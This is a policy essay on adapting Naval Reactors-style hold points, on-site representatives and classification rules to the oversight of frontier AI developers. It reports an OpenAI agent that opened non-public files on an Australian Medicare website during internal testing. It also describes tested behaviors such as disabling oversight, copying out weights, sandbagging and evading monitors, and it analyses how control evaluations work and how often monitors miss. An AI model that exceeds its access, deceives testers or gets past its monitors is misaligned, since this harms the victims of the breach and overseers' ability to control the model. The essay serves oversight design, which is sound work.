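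OpenAI can also approve the members of some assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the article cites Apollo's own announcement for the limits on interviews.

Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. These terms are reasonable for routine questions but much weaker if an employee knows about a problem that the company would rather not confirm. At Naval Reactors' laboratories, anyone can take a safety concern straight to the field office and remain anonymous.

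OpenAI's employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. That fear could weaken the assessments even if the firings were justified.

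Time has been another limit. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Short visits can still be useful. In a later three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system, one person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities.

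A court may gain more power over OpenAI than any of its assessors have. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and sometimes change its practices, but a lawsuit usually comes after the damage and can take years.

### How much the evaluators depend on the companies

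METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges on its website that it uses access and tokens (the units in which companies measure use of their models) that developers provide. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive losing any one company's support.

METR still needs a developer's permission to conduct an assessment. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment it was offering was smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed for this kind of work, and METR could either accept or refuse. A Naval Reactors field office doesn't have to negotiate with a laboratory over which tests it may observe.

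OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat Goodfire's findings as an independent judgment of OpenAI.

An overseer funded by the industry it oversees can still be effective. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is funded by dues from the nuclear utilities it inspects, and it has still given some of them harsh reviews. But a utility that quit INPO would have had trouble with its insurer and its regulator, while an AI developer that ends an evaluator's contract faces mainly bad publicity.

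Evaluators with more access are also more attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Its researchers now work inside Anthropic, so a future break-in could do more damage.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order directs the NSA's director to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then volunteer a covered model for the government to examine.

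Under the order, the examination can last up to 30 days and comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some news reports instead describe it as 30 days before public release, which is a later deadline.

This doesn't give the government a hold point. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, officials could ask the developer to delay its release. The developer might well agree, especially if it wanted government contracts, but if it refused, officials would need some other law to stop the release.

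The order is also narrow, and might not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The NSA's long experience with codes and computer networks should make it a good judge of a model's hacking ability, but it has had less reason to hire people who study whether a model deceives its developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The same criticism applies to Naval Reactors. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers' agreements with the government restrict their work for other clients, so they wouldn't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies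 would still make the final decision.

### Safety measures agreed in secret

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. The agencies missed the August 1 deadline without any public announcement, then met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta at the White House a few days later to finish it. The review would cover only "closed" models, which their developers keep under tight control, and exempt models that anyone can download (The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*).

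The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House's talks with AI firms as work on secret safety measures. Lawmakers were criticizing the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while the companies were offering ideas that would let them continue to receive federal contracts.

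The public therefore can't tell what the government may see under the framework, what a company must do if a test goes badly, or who runs the tests. Naval Reactors is secretive about its reactors, but anyone can read the 1982 order that sets out its director's responsibilities.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secrecy is less worrying than it looks, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and so the government has little to hide. It adds that officials mainly want an early look at abilities useful for cyberattack and defense, which they would naturally keep private. That is a good reason to classify test results but a poor one to hide the procedure, since a foreign government would learn little from knowing who can ask for a delay.

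### The government's testing center

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, is the main civilian agency that tests AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It used to publish assessments of what models could do, but in June officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models internally.

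CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación. Naval Reactors has requested about six times what CAISSI receives just for the pay and benefits of its 246 Energy Department employees. Executive Order 14409 called for hiring more cybersecurity specialists but didn't provide for more people to test AI models.

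In April the White House asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His replacement left within months, and the head of the parent institute is now also the center's acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center influence and money. The director of Naval Reactors has direct access to the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy, and neither can act alone to remove him for telling them something they dislike. CAISI's acting director has no similar protection.

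Some developers want a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps because one competent federal tester would be easier to deal with than several rival agencies. But CAISI is in a weak position if it has to rely on the companies it tests to defend its budget.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how the government learns about AI incidents and recommend ways to respond under existing laws, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

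None of these tasks puts anyone inside a company. The force's other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of AI developers. The force could therefore pass what it learns to the commission, which can sue, but it has no known power of its own to stop a release.

Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission with experience in finance and cybersecurity. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he has never been an AI researcher. The 1982 order wouldn't allow someone with an equivalent background to run Naval Reactors. The comparison is a little unfair to Clayton, whose job is to coordinate policy rather than approve designs, but nobody else in the federal government is responsible for approving AI designs either.

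Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said the country had promoted aviation and aviation safety at the same time and would do the same with AI. Aviation is an awkward example, because Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission in 1996, after a fatal ValuJet crash raised doubts about combining promotion with safety. Naval Reactors combines them more successfully, but it relies on engineers who can refuse a bad design.

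### Proposals for government supervision

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes much stronger powers. Congress would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company accepted government supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, watch meetings and interview employees at any level. They could also choose how to respond. They might start by spreading good safety practices among developers, then delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a company's license.

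Wills takes this model mainly from banking. He argues that it suits AI because supervisors can learn as the technology changes, while fixed rules would soon be out of date. He accepts that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily, or become too friendly with companies that pay far better than the government. His summary of the proposal mentions civilian nuclear power but not Naval Reactors. His supervisors would resemble Naval Reactors in their access to information and their power to stop work, but the company would still own and design its models.

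A more intensive version would give each developer its own permanent team of supervisors. The team could notice changes between formal reviews, including when a company uses a dangerous model internally, which may happen long before its release. Periodic inspections are also easier to prepare for when companies know what the inspector will ask. Permanent teams would be expensive, but few would be needed because only a handful of American companies train the most capable models.

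Bank supervision may be a more useful comparison than nuclear inspection for oversight inside AI developers. Bank supervisors mostly study records and question managers, and can do much of that remotely, whereas nuclear inspectors have to look at pipes and pumps. Much of the evidence about an AI model is also in records, so supervisors might need to work on site only for certain tasks, such as examining the model weights, which are too valuable to send elsewhere.

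But banking also shows that good information isn't enough. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Naval Reactors partly avoids this problem by making people get approval before they depart from a requirement, so work stops unless headquarters agrees.

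A 2025 paper proposes safety features for a centralized government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Such a project would be structured most like Naval Reactors, because the government would direct the work itself and could stop it without asking a company.

An older article in *War on the Rocks*, a defense publication, calls for a naval AI equivalent of Rickover, the program's founder. It is mostly of historical interest here, because a Navy official can decide what goes aboard Navy ships but has no such authority over what OpenAI or Anthropic sells to everyone else.

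## How would an office like Naval Reactors work inside an AI developer?

No such office exists. The hypothetical one described below combines Naval Reactors' methods with parts of several published proposals. The description leaves out the obstacles to creating it.

Suppose Congress bans companies from training models above a certain size unless they accept supervision, as Wills proposes, and creates a federal AI office to supervise them. The office's director must have worked on frontier models and serves an eight-year term, which only two cabinet secretaries acting together can end early. The developer still designs, owns and sells its models, but each large model needs the office's approval at four hold points.

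This power could be shared among several people instead of given to one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a board of technical experts approve the training of new models and any expansion of what they are allowed to do. The proposal is for a government-run project, but a similar board could oversee this office. A board would be harder to pressure than a single director, but its members could blame one another for a bad decision, and Rickover's system depended on knowing who was responsible.

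### The field office

The office's representatives would work in the developer's building and report to a central technical staff in Washington. That staff would include specialists in training methods, computer security, biology and testing deceptive models. Representatives would read the developer's training plans, internal test results and incident logs without waiting for a summary. They could also sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. METR already has much of this access at Anthropic, but by invitation.

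The central staff write the requirements, and only they can approve an exception. One requirement might bar agents from using the internet unless a working monitor checks their actions. Suppose a research team finds that the monitor slows its agents and asks to switch it off for a week of routine tasks. The representative may think the request is sensible but can't grant it. Specialists in Washington consider it and put any disagreement in writing. If they decide that the monitor checks more than it needs to, they change the requirement for every developer.

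Naval Reactors based its specifications on thousands of reactor-years of experience. The AI office would start with much less, so it should expect to revise its requirements often.

A representative can also stop work between hold points by halting a training run or cutting off an agent's tools. After a serious stop, work resumes only when the director agrees. Engineers can usually restart training from a saved version of the model, so a stop leaves expensive chips idle but seldom ruins the run.

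Employees also need a way to raise the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff trigger an emergency pause and giving anyone with a safety concern a surrogate to argue the case anonymously. Someone would have to resolve the concern, not just record it.

### Before the training run

Suppose the developer wants to train a model with 16 times the effective compute of its last one. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as raw computing power. The representative examines how large the run will be, what behavior the training will reward, when the developer will test the unfinished model, and how it will protect the weights. She also reads the incident reports on the previous model, because the same training methods could reproduce its faults in a more capable model.

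Nobody can show today, before a model exists, that it will be safe. New abilities can surprise developers, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and a powerful enough model could be dangerous before its training ends. At best, a developer can offer a forecast based on smaller models, limits agreed in advance, and a demonstration that the people watching the training run can stop it. This should be enough for a conditional approval, under which the run continues to a certain size and then pauses until test results are in.

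Developers have disagreed about how often to test. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. This run would need four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's. The AI office could set a single rule for everyone, and also require a report whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting an ability should be well below the one for stopping work, so that the central staff have time to think.

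The office should refuse a training run if the developer can't explain a serious fault in its last model and plans to train the new one the same way. Weak security is another good reason to refuse, because no later test can undo the theft of the model's weights.

### Before internal use with tools

The developer's own engineers are usually the first to use a new model. They may let it write code, search the internet and run experiments, often with fewer safeguards than a public model has. The representative therefore needs to know what the model can access, who is monitoring it, and how quickly someone can shut down every running copy.

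Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo for American defense and intelligence agencies, has a useful list of behaviors to test for, including disabling oversight, copying out the model's own weights, underperforming on purpose, sabotaging a task and gaining access to a restricted tool. Apollo also recommends that agencies decide what results they expect before they run the tests. Otherwise, a developer with a finished model will be tempted to explain away a disappointing score.

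A clean result doesn't prove much by itself, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Apollo therefore also recommends control evaluations, in which testers assume the model will misbehave and check whether the safeguards would contain it.

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a forbidden action past the monitor, and it catches them all. By the calculation used for reactor accidents, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent. If agents attempted such actions 10,000 times a year, about 100 could get through. Even this estimate assumes that real attempts would resemble the testers'.

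Such evidence would justify a limited approval today. The model could start on low-stakes work with few permissions and gain more permissions as the results held up. Any worrying behavior would return it to controlled testing. The central staff should refuse approval if testers keep getting past the monitor or the logs are incomplete. A developer would have to fix weaknesses like those METR's staff found at Anthropic and OpenAI, and repeat the test, before giving a model more tools.

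### Before outside testing

At this stage, the representative would mostly examine the testers and the terms they work under. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' requirements, and says they must not own shares in the company they assess. The representative would also check that testers receive both the version the developer plans to release and one with its safeguards removed. Without the second version, testers may learn only that a filter works, and not what the model could do if someone got around it.

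The office should be satisfied with a written test plan, a security check of the testers' systems and enough time to do the work. It should also require testers to send their full findings to the central staff, including anything the developer wants to keep out of the published version. The federal government's examination, which is now voluntary, could take place at this point and would become compulsory.

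Refusal is awkward here because it delays the people most likely to find a fault. Refusal makes sense if a tester can't keep dangerous material safe, although the tester could often work in the developer's building instead. If the developer's terms are too narrow, the central staff should order the developer to widen them.

### Before release

The representative now compares the tested model with the one the developer wants to release, since late changes can make earlier results useless. She reads the outside reports in full and checks what the developer did about each problem they found. She also asks how the developer would withdraw the model after an accident. A developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so it should need much stronger evidence of safety before doing so.

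Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at each checkpoint, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the project is safe enough to continue. The developer has to make the argument, so engineers with concerns would not have to prove that the project is unsafe, as NASA's engineers had to during *Columbia*'s last flight.

The simplest safety case today is that a model isn't capable of doing serious harm. As models improve, this gets harder to argue, and the developer has to show that its safeguards work. The office might approve a model with dangerous abilities if skilled attackers had repeatedly failed to break those safeguards and the developer planned to release it gradually. But it should refuse to approve the model if outside biologists found that it gave real help with making a pathogen and testers could still get past its filters.

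Wills suggests that, rather than refuse a model outright, supervisors could require changes to it or delay its wider release so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt.

By this time the developer has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers, so the office will face the most pressure at this point. That is a good reason to settle as much as possible at the earlier hold points.

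### How many people would it need?

The Department of Energy has 246 approved posts at Naval Reactors, and Mueller and colleagues put the laboratories' combined staff at just over 8,000. At the same ratio, a developer with 3,000 technical staff would have about 92 overseers (3,000 × 246/8,000), though other ways of counting give different numbers.

| Basis for the ratio | Overseers for 3,000 technical staff |
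|---|---|
| All 246 approved posts | 92 |
| The 230 posts filled on average in fiscal 2025 | 86 |
| Representatives at the two main laboratories in 2003 | 76, all on site |
| The laboratory field office today, estimated from its share of pay | 26, all on site |

This estimate is rough because the 246 posts aren't an exact count of the laboratories' overseers, and because the 8,000 laboratory employees include support staff, while the developer's 3,000 are all technical. If 2,000 of the laboratory employees were in support jobs, the same calculation would give 123 overseers.

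Still, even the smallest estimate is more than four times the size of METR's team of six at Anthropic. Keeping one representative on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. A field office of 26 could keep two on duty, perhaps one for training runs and one for agents, and have 16 people left to read plans and test results.

Ninety-two people would cost about $22 million a year at Naval Reactors' average of about $243,000 a person, and experienced AI researchers would probably cost more. That $22 million is more than twice the budget of the Commerce Department's testing center.

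Headcount also matters less when software does so much of the work. OpenAI recently searched the records of billions of agent runs for misbehavior. If 92 people each read one record a minute for a full working year, they would read about 11 million, roughly 1 percent of one billion. The field office would have to rely on automated monitors and spend much of its time checking that they worked.

### The Medicare breach

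In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. The company found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Because this happened during internal use, a check just before release would not have prevented it.

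Australia's government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to build a timeline in Australian time.

| Period | Length | Could an on-site office have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on June 19 to OpenAI's internal record, made by August 12 | Up to 54 days | Only with better monitoring |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email on September 10 | At least 29 days | Yes, perhaps to a day or two |
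| Email to an official reading it on September 11 | About 36 hours | Yes, with a direct call |
| Official reading it to the prime minister's office hearing on September 19 | 8 days | Perhaps |

A direct reporting line would have helped most with the 29 days. A representative who saw the entry in OpenAI's incident log could have told the central staff that day, and the staff could have called Australia's cyber intelligence agency. Instead, OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

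OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but a month looks too long. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed the weakness four days after reading the email and took the website offline that evening. Until then, anyone else who discovered the weakness might have used it.

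Governments can move urgent warnings much faster. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who suggests copying the system for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, so representatives should be able to send a provisional notice and correct it later. According to press reports in September, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure". OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, but a representative who could read the log wouldn't have to wait for that decision.

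For the first 54 days, OpenAI hadn't found the breach, so its incident log had no entry for a representative to report. The office could have helped only by requiring a better monitor before the agent got internet access, and even that monitor might not have noticed the breach among so many ordinary searches. Naval Reactors had similar trouble detecting the leak on USS *Houston*.

An office at OpenAI also couldn't have fixed Australia's defenses. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Australian officials then rated its impact as low, which may help explain why news of it took so long to reach his office. A call from another government might have got their attention sooner. But the office would report to Washington, where officials could have their own reasons to wait, so the law would have to require the office to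 warn victims abroad.

### What should stay secret?

The office could classify much less than Naval Reactors does. The strongest case for classification is model weights, since a thief could run them without the developer's safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign government without official help. Only the people who handle the weights would need a clearance, and customers could use the model as they do now.

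If a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen or attacking a power grid, the test questions and the model's answers should also stay secret. The public could still learn that the model had crossed a danger threshold and what the office did about it. Security details, such as the locations of the weights and the known gaps in a monitor, should be secret too, though the office could describe a gap publicly once the developer had closed it.

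Anthropic also withholds information about computing power and training because it is commercially sensitive. Representatives would need to see that information, but ordinary confidentiality rules could protect it. Classifying it would let a company cite national security to hide an embarrassing decision.

The hold points should be public, along with the number of exceptions and refusals and the dates when the office learned of incidents. With those dates, anyone could have calculated the 29-day delay in the Medicare case without waiting for a senator to request the documents.

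Governments can want secrecy as much as companies do. On September 18 the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to discuss the breach publicly without mutual agreement. The website had already been offline for three days. He may have worried that other systems had the same weakness, but a classification rule should require officials to state such a reason and set a date for publication.

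### Classification, expertise and authority

A representative with the authority to stop training runs but little technical knowledge would have to ask the developer's engineers whether a run was dangerous. He might approve whatever they recommended, or stop so many harmless runs that Congress took the authority away.

Outside experts at AI developers now can't make the companies act on what they find. METR, for example, can find a serious weakness in an Anthropic model and publish it, but Anthropic decides whether to keep using the model. The nuclear industry's inspectors were in much the same position at Peach Bottom until the government shut the plant down.

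The case for classification is less obvious, because experts with legal authority could do a lot with unclassified evidence. But without clearances, they might never hear from intelligence agencies that a foreign government was trying to steal a particular model. Developers would also have a good excuse to keep their most dangerous test results from the field office, so the director could approve a release without seeing the strongest evidence against it.

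Classification would do the most harm in an office that lacked both technical expertise and authority over the developer. Officials who couldn't tell a dangerous test result from an embarrassing one would probably classify both, and they couldn't make the developer fix the underlying problems.

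## Where does the analogy fail for commercial AI firms?

The office described above would oversee companies that own their products, sell them to the public and compete to improve them. Naval Reactors has never overseen such companies. Congress could remove some of these differences through legislation, but at least two would probably remain, because nobody can yet write a specification for a safe AI model and an American office can't stop AI development in China.

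### One customer or millions

Naval Reactors' main reactor manufacturer, BWX Technologies (BWXT), has only one customer for its naval reactors. On its website in 2022, the company called itself the Navy's sole manufacturer of them. The Navy also orders years ahead. Under one set of contracts, worth about $2.6 billion with options, BWXT will deliver components over six to eight years. In May, BWXT (2026) announced another $1.4 billion in orders, mostly for materials that take a long time to obtain, and the Navy can add more orders each year through 2030.

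If Naval Reactors headquarters rejects a component, the ship is delayed. The manufacturer may lose money on the repair, but it can't lose the Navy's business to a rival that sells a riskier reactor sooner.

An AI developer pays for a training run with its own or its investors' money and earns it back by selling the finished model. If an overseer delays the model's release for three months, many of the developer's customers can switch to a competitor in an afternoon. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI says it expects this competitive pressure to grow as AI speeds up AI research.

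BWX Technologies also has shareholders, so profit alone isn't the obstacle. Much of the pressure comes from rivals, and requiring every American developer to observe the same hold points would remove a good part of it. The government could also use its purchasing power. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies stop buying products for sensitive work if those products rely on unevaluated frontier models. This would help, but developers have many other customers.

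AI companies would still face foreign competition and lose money by waiting. While the Navy pays for its own caution, an AI office would impose caution on companies that have to pay for it, which would give them a reason to fight every delay.

### Who owns the laboratory?

The government owns the Bettis and Knolls laboratories and has replaced the companies that run them. The buildings, the designs and most of the staff can stay when a contractor leaves. If Anthropic or OpenAI refused an instruction, the government couldn't bring in another company to run the same laboratory, because the developer owns the model and employs the people who understand it.

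This difference in ownership is smaller than it looks. Private companies own the two yards that build the Navy's nuclear ships and the factories that make the reactor parts, and Naval Reactors enforces its requirements there through contracts and certification. Civilian nuclear plants also belong to private owners, who must obey their regulator to keep their licenses. Licensing could therefore give the government much of the control over AI firms that ownership would.

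The AI office couldn't give the government control of a model's design. Headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors know why a valve has a certain leak limit because they or their predecessors approved the limit. The AI office's engineers would be studying a model the developer had designed, using the developer's records. They could learn a great deal, but the developer would usually know more.

### What would the specification say?

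An engineer can set a temperature limit for a reactor and use a sensor to check whether the reactor stays below it. Naval reactors are also fairly simple, and according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, they are small and stable enough to adjust to changes in operation without immediate action by an operator. Before the ship sails, an inspector can therefore check many of the properties that make its reactor safe.

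There is no agreed list of such properties for an AI model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls the dangerous ones "murky and contested". For instance, experiments suggest that an advanced model may deceive its developers to stop them from changing its goals, but researchers disagree about whether models would do this in ordinary use and how to measure the tendency. These properties are likely to appear during training, when they are also hardest to judge.

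Lawmakers have used computing power as a substitute because it is easier to count. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a rule based on training compute can miss the models that matter.

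Even counting the computing power used to train a model is difficult. An office that required a review at every fourfold increase would have to decide whether to count work repeated when engineers restart a failed training run from a saved version, and whether to count the computing power another model used to write the training data. It would also have to decide how to treat a new model that stays below the threshold but uses a better design discovered by a model above it. Developers would have a reason to favor whichever answers let them avoid the review.

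Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount on AI research or computing, and would often cover its procedures, such as how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by its staff. Naval Reactors also relies heavily on procedures, so this part of its work would transfer well. A representative can check whether a monitor was running and whether anyone reviewed its alerts, even if nobody can define a safe model.

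Although Rickover's engineers had to write specifications for a plant that nobody had built, they had a working theory of fission that let them calculate whether a chain reaction would start or stop. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a model will deceive someone. An AI office modeled on Naval Reactors could inspect a developer's conduct closely, but it couldn't certify the finished model with the confidence that Naval Reactors has in a reactor. This is probably the most important difference, and it will remain until the science improves.

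### Seven weeks at the top

The heavy components of a naval reactor take four to eight years to make. Frontier models change much faster. The research group Epoch AI combines test results into a single index of AI ability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for four months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, about 30 models would take the lead in the four years needed to make the quickest heavy component.

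One developer's releases show what a reviewer would face:

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the previous one | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | 149.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | 158.6 |

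A 30-day review, the maximum under the current voluntary arrangement, would last longer than two of these gaps and use up more than half of a typical leader's seven weeks.

Many releases are small steps, though, judging by the scores. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 was barely ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI's margins of error are wider than any single step in the table. An office could save its full review for large changes and check the rest quickly, much as Naval Reactors can answer a ship at sea within a day or two. Representatives inside the developer could also start work when the training run began, months before a release.

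The seven-week figure also reflects an industry without compulsory hold points. If the office applied the same hold points to every firm, the pace would slow, which some people would consider a benefit.

At a Naval Reactors hold point, work cannot continue until headquarters answers. OpenAI supports compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but it wants a legal deadline. If the evaluators missed that deadline because they lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken oversight just by underfunding the evaluators.

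Fast development also leaves less time to learn about each design. The Navy has used so few core designs that engineers have had decades to find the faults in some of them, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months. But millions of people may use the model in that time, which gives the office far more evidence per month than a submarine provides. An office with enough staff and fast procedures could therefore manage the pace, though it would be a serious problem for a small office with slow procedures.

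### Can the government afford the experts?

Naval Reactors' budget request includes an average of about $243,000 per person in salary and benefits. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale is a little below $200,000. In 2025, leading AI developers commonly advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting company shares. That June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account, but one bonus of that size would exceed a year's salary and benefits for everyone covered by the Naval Reactors request.

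Wills replies that government can instead offer the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. This appeal has worked for Naval Reactors, which gives young engineers real authority. It would work less well at an office that could only advise.

OpenAI proposes that the Commerce Department's testing center get hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor program, which could recruit quickly and pay competitively. It would also like experienced researchers to serve temporarily in government. They would bring current knowledge, but an engineer who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to anger that developer. Naval Reactors has less of this problem because it promotes from within.

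The office could instead copy Naval Reactors and train graduates itself, but it would wait years for senior staff, and some of what they had learned would be out of date by then. It seems best to have a permanent core and a smaller number of temporary staff who couldn't oversee their former employers.

Pay is the easiest part to fix. If Congress let the office pay all 92 overseers in the earlier estimate $1 million each, the total would be $92 million a year, about one-seventh of what Naval Reactors has requested for its used-fuel building in Idaho for fiscal 2027 alone. Congress could afford these salaries, though it may dislike paying officials more than the President earns.

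### Keeping secrets in a public industry

Few people outside the Navy use a naval reactor, whereas AI developers sell to the public, and much of the research behind their models first appeared in papers anyone could read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, still think the government could classify some AI research, as it does nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act, to keep dangerous methods from hostile governments and terrorists.

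Their best historical example predates any such government rules. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others began withholding results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, and the secrecy worked because it kept them from discovering their mistake. They turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

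It could do the same to safety researchers. Mark and Scher cite Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that some became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects too. The team worked largely outside the big developers, using a publicly accessible commercial model and models that anyone could download. If the law had classified the methods or closed off the models, the developers might have taken longer to learn about the fault.

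Classification would also shrink the workforce. Naval Reactors hires American citizens who can get a clearance. But in 2022, about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States, according to the research group MacroPolo. Some of these researchers are now American citizens, but requiring a clearance for ordinary AI research would probably still push out a large share of the best people, and some would take their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

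An office that classified only weights, dangerous test results and security details would avoid most of this harm. But officials could gradually classify more, as Naval Reactors did with its report on the vending machine. Without firm limits on what it classifies, the office could end up knowing less about AI than the public does now.

### Could the government use existing law?

Naval Reactors gets its authority from a presidential order and several statutes. An AI office would have to find or create similar authority. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a law that would let the President require developers to submit models for testing. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, then considered the Defense Production Act at more length.

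Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep the military supplied during the Korean War. The Act lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets officials collect information from companies. President Biden used this last power in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on training and safety tests, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act lets the government even require testing, let alone stop work.

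Mark and Scher agree. They see the Act as a tool for increasing supply, while a stop order would reduce it. They also doubt that model weights count as a scarce material, because anyone who has them can copy them.

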